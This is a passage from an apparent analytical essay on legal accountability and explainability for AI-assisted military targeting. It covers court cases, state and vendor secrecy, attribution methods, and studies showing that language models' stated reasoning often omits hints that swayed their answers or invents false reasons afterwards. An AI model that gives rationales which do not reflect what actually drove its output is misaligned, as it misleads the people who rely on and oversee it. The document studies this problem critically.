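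How much a survivor learns depends heavily on which country attacked her. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019) compared how three states handle mistaken strikes and found Britain the most secretive. The United States released redacted investigation reports, and its freedom of information law pushed agencies to publish more. Germany had political reasons to appear open about its operations abroad, and several cases reached its courts. Marchant points out that even with the American reports, outsiders cannot tell how much remains classified.

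### What courts have asked states to show

Courts had to deal with undisclosed reasons for attacks long before militaries used AI in targeting. In 2006, in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the policy of targeted killing, under which the army attacked selected members of Palestinian armed groups. Two human rights groups had challenged the policy as a whole, so the state had to defend its legal rules but did not have to justify any single killing.

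The court held that such killings are lawful in some cases but not in others, and set conditions that each one must meet. The army needs thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he does, a burden the judges called heavy. It must arrest him instead if it can do so without undue risk. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. Afterwards, an independent body must investigate whether the army identified the right person and how it carried out the attack. In suitable cases, the state should compensate innocent civilians. No higher court could hear an appeal.

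The ruling therefore requires the army to show its grounds to an independent investigator, though not to the family. An inquiry of this kind later examined a 2002 strike in which a one-ton bomb killed Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and more than a dozen civilians. It reported in 2011 that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence and found no grounds for prosecution. An investigator applying the court's conditions to the strike on the motorcyclist would probably not accept a score of 0.87 as thoroughly verified information.

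The European Court of Human Rights asked for less in a case about a German colonel. In September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck in a riverbed near Kunduz. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *European Court of Human Rights Grand Chamber, Hanan vs Germany*, Colonel K., who commanded the local German base, ordered an airstrike on a group he believed to be insurgents. The strike killed dozens of people, including two sons of Abdul Hanan, an Afghan villager. An informant had told the Germans, through an intermediary, that only insurgents were there. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because the colonel had been convinced that no civilians were present.

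The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* records Hanan's complaint that the investigation had been ineffective and that he had no effective way to challenge the decision to close it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the strike itself was lawful. Germany had to show that its investigation could have established whether the colonel had committed a crime. In a final judgment, the Grand Chamber unanimously found no violation of the right to life, according to the court's announcement, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The judges accepted the prosecutors' conclusion about the colonel's state of mind partly because recordings of the radio traffic and infrared images from the aircraft supported his account.

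Hanan also failed in the German courts. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany* notes that the Constitutional Court refused to hear his complaints and that the Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim for compensation in 2016. Germany had made an ex gratia payment of $5,000, and Meloni's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* reports that victims received no other reparation. The ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), a statement by a Berlin human rights organisation, welcomes the European Court's finding that Germany had a duty to investigate. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the court's finding that Germany met this duty unconvincing.

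If the colonel had relied on a classifier instead of an informant, the same kind of investigation might never have examined the software. A log would show that the screen displayed a high score, and the recordings would show that he believed it. That would be enough to decide whether he intended to kill civilians, so prosecutors investigating his intent would have little reason to ask whether the score was reliable enough to believe.

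A Dutch court put more of the burden on the state. In June 2007, Dutch troops were defending Chora, a district in southern Afghanistan, against the Taliban when their side bombed a *quala*, a walled residential complex. Afghans who lost relatives sued the Netherlands for damages. The state said the complex was a military objective, and the District Court in The Hague asked what information had supported that belief. In November 2022 it held the bombing unlawful. According to Nasu in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, the judges found too little data for a reasonable commander to classify the complex as a military objective. The ruling came from a first-instance court and was open to appeal.

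An earlier joint investigation of the same fighting by the United Nations and Afghanistan's human rights commission found no violation. For the investigators, it was enough that one could conclude the force used was not disproportionate. The court wanted evidence supporting the choice of this particular building. The findings differ partly because only the investigators interpreted gaps in the evidence in the military's favor.

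### Cases that ended before the reasons came out

American courts have mostly dismissed lawsuits over drone strikes without examining the government's grounds. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed Nasser al-Aulaqi's lawsuit to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials called a leader of al-Qaeda there. The judge held that the father could not sue on his son's behalf and that such decisions belonged to the elected branches. A strike killed Anwar in 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son two weeks later. When the family sued for damages, another judge ruled in 2014 that a court could hear the claim but that the law offered no remedy against the officials involved. The family did not appeal.

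A lawsuit over foreign victims also failed. A 2012 strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Their family asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2017, saying that judges should not second-guess the executive's choice of targets. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately that congressional oversight of such strikes was "a joke". In these cases, the government did not have to show any evidence about the people it had killed.

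In a later suit, Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera, claimed that an American software program had analysed his travel and communications and that officials had put him on a list of people to kill. A judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because his allegations did not make it plausible that he was on such a list. The judge initially allowed the claim of his fellow plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five strikes in Syria. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security even if the case cannot proceed without it, and the judge dismissed Kareem's claim too. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes. A person who suspects that software selected him would therefore have to show that it did before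 the government has to tell him anything.

In a coalition, secrecy can also keep the reasons for a strike from the state that carries it out. On the night of 2 June 2015, a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside exploded, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its part until 2019. In January 2025, a commission of inquiry led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and did not have enough information of its own to check it.

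A Dutch officer, known as the red card holder, could have vetoed the strike. The planners expected the damage to stay within the industrial area around the factory, but the standard method for estimating civilian harm does not calculate the effect of explosives stored in the target. To know that he should veto the strike, the officer would have needed to ask what was in the factory, how much was there and who was living nearby. An analyst who has the authority to override an AI system but cannot see the basis for its answer is in much the same position.

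The commission could question Dutch ministers and officers but had no power over the American agencies that had supplied the intelligence. So a survivor could not get a full answer from either government. The Dutch could say they had relied on their ally in good faith, and the Americans could say the Dutch had made the final decision. If an ally's model had produced the intelligence, the Dutch would have had even less to tell survivors.

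### What a commander needs and what a judge needs

Nasu, a law professor at West Point writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways of applying the law of war. In the operational application, armed forces build the law into training, orders and supervision beforehand so that a commander can act within it while fighting. In the adjudicative application, courts and inquiries use the law afterwards to punish people, award compensation or find a state responsible. The rules are the same, but the people applying them have different information and must settle different questions.

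The commander needs reasons before the strike, when he has to decide whether a report is good enough to act on and can still send a drone to check or wait for another source. A judge has to establish afterwards what the commander believed and whether a reasonable person could have believed it, often with only photographs of the crater, medical records and witnesses. Nasu notes that the attack usually destroys the evidence of how a site was being used, and that the enemy may remove whatever is left.

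Doubt about whether a man is a civilian has different consequences before a strike and at a war crimes trial. Before the strike, a commander in doubt must presume that the man is a civilian. At trial, doubt helps the accused, because the prosecution must prove that no reasonable person could have taken the victim for a combatant. If the system had given the motorcyclist a score of 0.5, that uncertainty should have kept the commander from attacking, but it could also help acquit the commander later.

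Nasu thinks external reviewers have moved too far from how commanders apply the law. He criticises UN inquiries into fighting in Gaza and Lebanon for inferring violations from the damage, and the Hague court for lowering the standard of proof and shifting the burden to the government. In his view, reviewers should not require a force to supply operational information to support its legal assessment. They should defer to military judgment where they lack expertise or access, and find a violation only if verifiable evidence shows that the target could not have been military or that the civilian harm could not have been justified.

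He is right that a ruined house proves little, since the Taliban may have been firing from it an hour earlier or the pilot may have been aiming at something else. But his rule would leave many unsupported strikes beyond challenge. A building beside a road could nearly always have held weapons. If the force withholds its file and the bomb has destroyed what was in the building, a survivor can rarely prove that there were no weapons, even when nobody had good reason to think there were.

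The ILA American Branch's *Accountability Without Access*, an essay on how outsiders can assess attacks, describes an objection from military and government lawyers that outside reviewers lack the information the commander had. The essay still treats these reviewers' work as essential because forces are so rarely held to account. The lawyers' objection is a good reason for outsiders to be cautious in their conclusions, but it is much weaker when it comes from a government that has the information and refuses to release it.

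Nasu says that states still owe full compliance with the law, even where outsiders cannot verify it, and that the law depends mainly on states' good faith. That leaves people inside the force to examine the commander's reasons. If they cannot examine an AI output either, they can act in good faith and still not know whether the output was right.

### When the state no longer knows its grounds

Suppose the survivor of the warehouse strike finds a court willing to hear her. The state produces a log showing that the software ranked the building first and that an officer approved it as a target. Since then, the company has replaced the model and kept no copy. The officer remembers only that the ranking was high. The state can't give her its grounds for the strike, even if it wants to, because it can no longer find out what they were.

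The result depends on who loses when evidence is missing. Courts and commentators have supported at least three approaches.

| Rule on missing evidence | If the state withholds its grounds | If the state cannot reconstruct them |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove that the attack was unlawful, as Nasu prefers | The claimant usually loses | The claimant usually loses |
| The state must support its claim that the target was military, as at The Hague | The state loses | The state loses unless other evidence supports the attack |
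| The court may hold a refusal to provide evidence against the state | The state may lose | The result depends on whether the state was to blame for the loss |

A criminal court has to use something like the first rule, because it should not imprison an officer for a gap in the records. The argument for using that rule in a claim for compensation is weaker. The rule would reward a state for buying a system it cannot explain and for letting the vendor delete old versions. The survivor had no say in either choice and could not have preserved the evidence. Putting the loss on the state would also give it a reason to keep better records.

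Defenders of the first rule can reply that states sometimes lose evidence in good faith, and that an armed group could store rockets in a bakery, remove them after the strike and have the baker bring a claim. Judges could meet part of this objection by asking the claimant to produce evidence first, such as delivery notes and customers' testimony. The state would then have to answer with whatever evidence it had, and would lose because of the model's opacity only if the output had been decisive.

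Courts can also reach a finding without knowing what caused a mistake. Nasu describes how a claims commission set up by Eritrea and Ethiopia after their 1998–2000 war dealt with an Eritrean attack on the airfield at Mekele. Two of the four sorties dropped cluster munitions on a civilian neighbourhood instead. The commission considered errors in computer programming and inaccurate targeting data but could not determine the cause. It drew adverse inferences from Eritrea's refusal to provide information. It declined to find that Eritrea had deliberately attacked civilians, but it held that the repeated failures showed "a lack of essential care", made worse by Eritrea's failure to prevent them from happening again.

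This precedent is in tension with Nasu's closing remark that the use of AI leaves the risk of technical errors outside the scope of adjudication. The commission did not need to identify the technical error to find Eritrea responsible. Nasu himself favours this way of reasoning from patterns, because repeated mistakes are better evidence of a force's precautions than any single strike.

Patterns may be especially useful as evidence when a force relies on software, since one model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of files. Suppose a force attacks 200 buildings that its system labelled as depots, after tests had shown an error rate of 4 per cent. It should expect about eight mistakes. If investigators find 30, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and they can ask why the force did not notice and stop. They would need to know which strikes had relied on the model, but not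 why it confused bakeries with depots. Even the number of strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria is classified.

### Intent, recklessness and a score on a screen

To convict a commander, a prosecutor must also prove the commander's state of mind. The tribunal that tried Galić accepted recklessness as sufficient, meaning that a person knows of a serious risk to civilians and takes it anyway. Nasu reports that the drafters of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, deliberately left recklessness out. The court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have interpreted knowledge of a consequence as near certainty that it will follow.

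The difference matters for the strike on the motorcyclist, whose score of 0.87 meant only a 12 per cent chance that he was a fighter. If the commander knew this, a court following *Galić* could well find him reckless. At the International Criminal Court, he could say that he had hoped to kill a fighter, and an 88 per cent chance of being wrong might not amount to near certainty. If he thought 0.87 meant an 87 per cent chance, he would probably escape conviction under either standard. The log records only the number on his screen, so the prosecutor would need other evidence of how he understood it. If a force never explains its scores, its commanders are more likely to misunderstand them, and a court is more likely to believe a commander who falsely claims that he did.

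Nasu objects to recklessness as a standard because lawful attacks often involve a known risk to civilians. A commander who bombs a real headquarters expecting to kill two civilians next door accepts such a risk, and proportionality may allow it. The objection is strong in that case but weaker when the risk is that the target himself is a civilian, because proportionality does not permit a commander to attack a man who probably isn't a fighter. A court could apply recklessness to mistakes about who the target is and the proportionality rule to bystander harm.

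Responsibility can also be lost when one organisation relies on another. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, advisers to the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal thought it inappropriate to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. A commander who relied on a model could make the same argument. But the officials who had worked on the Belgrade target could at least be questioned about it. An engineer who trained a model three years before a strike would know nothing about the target, and Kwik and Van Engers' comparison with the trader Coscia shows how hard it would be to prove that the engineer intended the result.

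Criminal trials are therefore a poor way to obtain reasons for most AI-assisted strikes. An inquiry into the state's responsibility is more likely to obtain them, because it can examine whether the force took adequate precautions without having to find a guilty person. The UN and Pentagon inquiries into the strike on the school in Minab can do the same.

### Secrecy inside secrecy

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes two barriers to oversight. National security agencies are already a black box, because the public, legislators and courts see little of what happens inside them. When an agency adopts AI systems that its own officials do not fully understand, it adds a second black box inside the first. Outsiders have usually had to trust the agency's lawyers, inspectors and senior officials to check decisions on their behalf. Deeks worries that these insiders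 will find checking decisions harder, while outsiders can't tell whether they are still doing it.

A vendor may also treat its training data, test results and model settings as commercial secrets, and its contract may restrict what the government can disclose. Suppose the survivor's lawyer asks the defence ministry why the warehouse came first. The ministry says the company holds the details of the model. The company says the ministry has classified the inputs and how it used the system. Both answers may be true. An expert cleared to read the ministry's files might still have no right to test the model, and the company's engineers might never have seen the intelligence used as input.

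State secrecy and vendor secrecy need separate remedies. A judge can read classified evidence in private, or appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to challenge it on the claimant's behalf. The Yugoslav tribunal held that states had to comply with its requests for information because its authority came from the UN Security Council. Nasu notes that other international courts lack this power and depend on states to cooperate. Governments have more control over vendor secrecy than over an ally's intelligence because they write the contracts. Before buying a system, when their bargaining position is strongest, they can insist on access for investigators and courts.

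A government could grant all of this and still be unable to explain the ranking to the survivor. Even with the inputs, the logs and a working copy of the model, what a cleared expert can learn about the ranking depends on how well anyone can recover a model's reasons.

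## Whether a system's reasons can be recovered

An expert who has the inputs, the logs and a working copy of the model can rerun the ranking of the warehouse, but how much she learns depends on the kind of software. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. For some older tools, she can give a faithful explanation of every result. If a language model drafts the recommendations, however, she may get a well-written page of reasons and be unable to tell whether any of them affected the answer.

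### Rules and pictures

A rule-based tool follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "flag any building that trucks visited on five or more nights in the past fortnight". When it flags the warehouse, it can print the rule and list the nights. That explanation is faithful because nothing else went into the result, and a legal adviser can dispute all of it. She can point out that the tool counted one truck twice, or that the rule would also flag bakeries. The difficulties are practical, since a large tool may apply thousands of rules, and once the people who wrote them have left, nobody may remember why they chose five nights instead of eight.

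An image classifier has no such rule to print. To find which part of a picture mattered, software can cover one patch at a time, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.85 as a tank. If the score drops to 0.30 with the turret covered but hardly changes with the trees covered, the turret mattered most. Colouring each patch by the size of the drop produces a heatmap. If most of the colour is on the snow, an adviser has a good objection. But a heatmap shows only where the evidence was, which is why the maps for a husky and a flute in Wood's example looked almost the same.

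An adviser usually does better to look at an ordinary photograph herself, but she can't do that with sensor data that people cannot read by eye. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) describes underwater vehicles that must classify objects despite currents and the noise of animals and ships. The vehicles' operators need help interpreting probabilities, often in real time.

The probability on the screen may also be badly wrong. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its reported confidence was 90 per cent. The general who described the failure blamed the training data, and a heatmap of a single picture might never have revealed that fault.

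### Dividing a score among its features

A model that scores people from many data sources leaves the adviser no picture to look at. The usual way to explain its scores is feature attribution, which divides a score among the pieces of data that went into it. The best-known version uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a game among players who had won them together. Feature i receives

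φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Put another way, the software adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when feature i arrives, and takes the average.

Suppose the motorcyclist's score of 0.87 depended on only three features: his phone contacts, his routes and the addresses he visited. To run the model "without" a feature, the software replaces his value with one typical of the town. Suppose also that a man who is typical in all three respects scores 0.05. The motorcyclist's contacts alone raise that to 0.35, his routes alone to 0.10 and his addresses alone to 0.15. Contacts and routes together raise it to 0.55, contacts and addresses to 0.65, and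 routes and addresses to 0.25.

| Order of adding the features | Rise from contacts | Rise from routes | Rise from addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts, routes, addresses | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Contacts, addresses, routes | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Routes, contacts, addresses | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Routes, addresses, contacts | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Addresses, contacts, routes | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
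| Addresses, routes, contacts | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.465 | 0.140 | 0.215 |

The averages add up to 0.82, the gap between his score and the typical man's. The formula gives the same result directly. For contacts it is (⅓ × 0.30) + (⅙ × 0.45) + (⅙ × 0.50) + (⅓ × 0.62) = 0.465.

The adviser could learn only from the attribution that more than half of the rise came from the man's contacts. She can now tell the commander that the score depends mainly on contacts that the man's trade would explain.

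But the numbers depend on whom the software compares him with. If it fills the gaps with values typical of other phone repairers, and a typical phone repairer scores 0.80, the three contributions add up to only 0.07. Both sets of figures are correct. The second is more useful to her because it shows that the model gives high scores to phone repairers in general, which she couldn't learn from a display that showed only the first.

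Replacing one feature at a time also creates profiles of people who don't exist, such as a man with a fighter's contacts and a schoolteacher's routes, and the model may score them erratically. The full calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Three features require eight runs of the model, but 400 would require a 121-digit number of runs, so in practice the software tries a sample of the orders in which features can be replaced and estimates the rest.

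Similar methods pick out the passages of a text that most affected a classifier. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines these methods in classifiers that predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Its main finding is that legal experts disagree with the methods' choice of passages. A passage can help a classifier predict a judgment without being a reason a lawyer would give for it.

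### Changing a fact and running it again

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the result. Suppose the system flags anyone who scores 0.60 or more. If the motorcyclist had visited only typical addresses, he would have scored 0.55 and not been flagged. If his contacts had been typical, he would have scored 0.25. Typical routes would not have changed the result, because he would still have scored 0.65.

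An adviser can use a counterfactual more easily than a table of contributions because it shows her which objection would be enough to change the result. If his brother was carrying the phone on the days of those visits, she doesn't need to dispute the contacts. But several counterfactuals can be true at once, and whoever designs the display chooses which one she sees. None of them helps her decide whether 0.60 was a sensible threshold.

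An adviser can also choose which fact to change, to test whether the system responds to facts that matter in law. *JPO* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict criminal judgments. Lawyers working with the researchers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, and the researchers counted how often the prediction changed as it should. An adviser could do the same with a target file by adding that a clinic has opened on the building's ground floor. If the system still recommends the attack, its recommendation doesn't depend on the building's protected status. If the recommendation changes, she has learned less, because the system may have reacted only to the word "clinic". The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, and one rerun may take seconds.

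Source tracing, which links each claim to the record behind it, can show the adviser that a report is out of date but not whether it affected the output. Legal citations by a language model raise the same problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download. When told to justify a verdict by naming the governing authority, the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then kept the facts the same, replaced that authority with an unrelated one, and read the developing verdict from the model's internal activity. In a test on US precedents, the verdict changed in at most 21.7 per cent of cases. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, it changed in 30.0 to 76.7 per cent.

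The unchanged verdicts were not necessarily bad, because a lawyer who already knew the answer might also stick to it if given the wrong statute. But a correct citation is poor evidence that the model reached its verdict by applying the law it cited.

### The report that Maven drafts legal justifications

This would matter a great deal if a language model were already writing the legal case for strikes. In March 2026 Military Times reported that Maven used Claude to rank targets, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way", but gave no source for this. Earlier that month, Robert Booth and Dan Milmo wrote in the Guardian that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". Their article, reposted as *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, also gives no source for the claim, which does not mention Claude. The Decoder's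 *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* repeats the claim and credits the Guardian, so it provides no independent support.

Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets, and describes the lawyer's advice to the commander as a separate step. None of the language-model tools that CSIS lists in Maven drafts justifications for strikes. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a unit could have used the tool for assembling new functions to build a drafting aid.

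The report is plausible but unconfirmed. None of these accounts supports it with a document, a demonstration or a named witness, and none rules it out.

The two versions of the claim also describe different things. In computer science, "automated reasoning" usually means applying written rules step by step. If Palantir's system checks targets against a no-strike list and the rules of engagement in this way, a legal adviser can replay every step, which she cannot do with a memo from a language model.

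### Why a fluent rationale may not be the reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from all the text before it. If it recommends the warehouse in its first line and lists its reasons underneath, those written reasons cannot have produced the recommendation, because they did not exist yet. They may happen to match what influenced it, but the model would have written reasons that fit the recommendation in either case.

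In a system with several components, the memo may have even less to do with the ranking. If a scoring model ranked the warehouse first and a language model then wrote the memo from the file, the language model had no access to the scoring model's calculation. It could only give reasons that would fit such a ranking.

In *JPO*, one model wrote legal reasoning for another to learn from. The first model could see the correct judgment, and in early experiments it argued backwards from it. Once it had to reason forwards from the facts, the model that learned from it responded better to changes in decisive facts. A staff that gives a chatbot an approved target and asks for a legal memo creates much the same conditions as those early experiments.

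Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model calculates the answer partly from it. But the text does not show the calculation behind each token, and it may read well but make no sense. In an example from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a model described the option it had chosen as "elegantly connecting the hidden variables", although nothing in the question connected the price of meat to the grain, vegetables and cooking oil it was supposed to explain.

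### Tests of stated reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether the stated reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

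The hints that models' written reasoning mentioned least often are similar to ordinary pressures in a targeting cell. One was that a Stanford professor believed in a particular answer, and when models switched to that answer, their reasoning mentioned the hint in 53.9 per cent of cases. Another was that the model itself had given the answer in an earlier conversation, which the reasoning mentioned in only 35.5 per cent of cases. An analyst might tell a system that the colonel thinks a building is a depot, or that last month's report called it one.

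A person who reads only the final answer learns even less. A rougher keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the workings but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 influenced cases the hint appeared in the working but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. A legal adviser should therefore ask for the working as well as the memo, though she may not get it because some companies do not release it.

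These percentages vary with the method. A different classifier applied to Young's cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged such hints 39 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. For example, a colonel's remark might prompt an analyst to look again at a building and find a good reason of her own. Her report would not be dishonest for leaving the remark out.

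Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer may work even less well. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein and the other expected names appeared more than 99 per cent of the time. The models' written reasoning affected their answers. When the researchers inserted a reason for leaving a name out into that reasoning, the name appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the reason.

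When the researchers asked why Einstein's name was missing, however, the models often gave a reason other than the planted one, such as the need to cover a range of fields. They disclosed the planted reason in 14.2 to 70.9 per cent of cases when it was plausible, for instance that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. When the reason was a hatred of humans, the rate was 1.0 to 17.9 per cent. Models might report reasons that arose without interference more openly, but an investigator who questions a model about an old recommendation has no way to know whether they do.

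Other researchers test a model's written reasoning one step at a time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a medical study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10 per cent of the steps individually affected the answer. Removing a step improved predictions about as often as it made them worse. Some of the steps that had no individual effect may have been redundant, since when two steps make the same point, removing either one can leave the answer unchanged.

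*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It replaces the model's internal activity at one step with activity from a version in which that step has different content, then checks whether the answer changes to match. Models score as less faithful on this test than on tests that only edit the text, although the more capable of the two models did better. This is some reason to hope that newer models are more faithful than the ones in most of these studies, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

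The best evidence for models' self-explanations comes from prediction experiments. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well models could predict another model's behaviour with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent after adjusting for how much improvement was possible. They therefore contain information about how models decide, but they can still mislead badly in a particular case. In a dilemma about swerving to avoid pedestrians, one model acted against its own explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation. An adviser who has only one memo about one building cannot tell whether the explanation in it is informative or misleading.

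### Arguments that a person can attack

Another approach is to have the model supply arguments and leave the conclusion to a formula that anyone can check. Gabriel Freedman and colleagues proposed this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024). The language model writes arguments for and against a claim. *MArgE* (2025) describes the structure as a set of arguments, lists of which ones attack or support others, and a starting score for each argument. A fixed formula then calculates the final strength of every argument, and the system accepts the claim if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5.

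Suppose the claim that the warehouse holds missile parts has a starting score of 0.5. One argument, that trucks come at night as they do at known depots, supports the claim with a strength of 0.6. Another, that a trade register lists the address as a bakery, attacks it with a strength of 0.3. When support is stronger than attack, one common formula multiplies the difference between them by the gap between the starting score and 1, then adds the result to the starting score. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65, so the system accepts it.

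The legal adviser now adds that bakeries take deliveries at night, which attacks the argument about trucks with a strength of 0.8. When the attack on an argument is stronger than its support, the argument loses a share of its score equal to the difference, so the truck argument falls to 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.12. The attack on the claim is now stronger than its support by 0.18, so the claim drops to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.18) = 0.41, and the system rejects it.

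This comes closer than the other methods to making an output contestable, because she can see a ground for it, attack that ground and change the result. The explanation is also faithful about the last stage, since the formula produces the verdict. But whether the result changes depends on the strength of her objection. If it had been 0.4 instead of 0.8, the truck argument would have kept a strength of 0.36, the claim would have ended at 0.53, and the system would still have accepted it. When a language model assigns the starting scores, nobody can fully see why it chose them, so part of the process is still opaque. The model may also have left out an argument that nobody in the room thinks to add.

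The method now has an interactive version, *ArgLLM-App* (2026). Freedman and colleagues tested the method on factual claims, but checking a claim about the world is easier than applying a legal standard. A strength of 0.5 is far from reasonable certainty. For proportionality, someone would have to score civilian deaths and military advantage on the same scale, so Woodcock's objection that they have no common unit applies here too. Young describes a similar limit in a method that translates questions into computer code. It guarantees faithful reasoning, but only for questions that someone can translate.

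### What a faithful explanation leaves open

People who ask whether an AI output "can be explained" often combine three questions: whether the explanation is faithful to how the system produced the output, whether anyone can understand it in the time available, and whether it bears on the legal test.

Fast operations leave little time to review a system's reasons. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, one aim in the US Army's exercises with Maven was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In Young's tests, the median length of a model's written reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, that would take about two and a half to 12 minutes to read, without checking anything. A lawyer reviewing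 a file weeks before a strike could easily read that much. Meerveld and Lindelauf make the same point about satellites, where a possible collision usually develops over hours or days and operators can audit the system's decisions in detail.

An explanation can be faithful and quick to read without justifying the output. Suppose a rule-based tool flags every man who visits three listed addresses in a month, and it flags a postman. The full explanation is that he visited three listed addresses in a month. An adviser can read that in two seconds, and it is accurate, but it gives her no reason to think he is a fighter. Better explanation methods would not help, because there are no further reasons to recover, and she would need evidence about the postman instead.

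An unfaithful explanation can also lead someone to a good justification. Suppose a language model's memo cites drone footage from 4 May that shows missile parts in the warehouse, although the ranking came from the truck traffic. If the adviser opens the footage and sees the parts, the footage gives the commander a ground for the attack. Investigators who want to correct the ranking would still need to know about the trucks.

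She can therefore treat a machine-drafted justification as a list of claims to check, whether or not it is faithful. Checking them will not show her what the memo left out, such as footage from 6 May of a crew taking the parts away. To find that, she could ask for a second memo that uses the same records to argue against the strike. If she has time for only one, she should read the second, because the staff who nominated the warehouse have already made the case for attacking it.

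## Whether reviewers question what the system recommends

A memo that argues against a strike is useful only if the adviser is willing to disagree with the system. The view that the commander's judgment is enough assumes that commanders will disagree when they should, and the procedural view assumes the same of analysts and lawyers. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September were less confident, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

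Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It could lead an analyst to accept a system's identification of a bakery as a depot. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it, and it could lead her to ignore a correct warning that the building now houses a clinic. Real cases can be hard to classify. Wood blamed the Vincennes disaster partly on overconfidence in the Aegis system, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats it as a case of aversion because the crew acted against what the system correctly showed.

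### Two tests with the public

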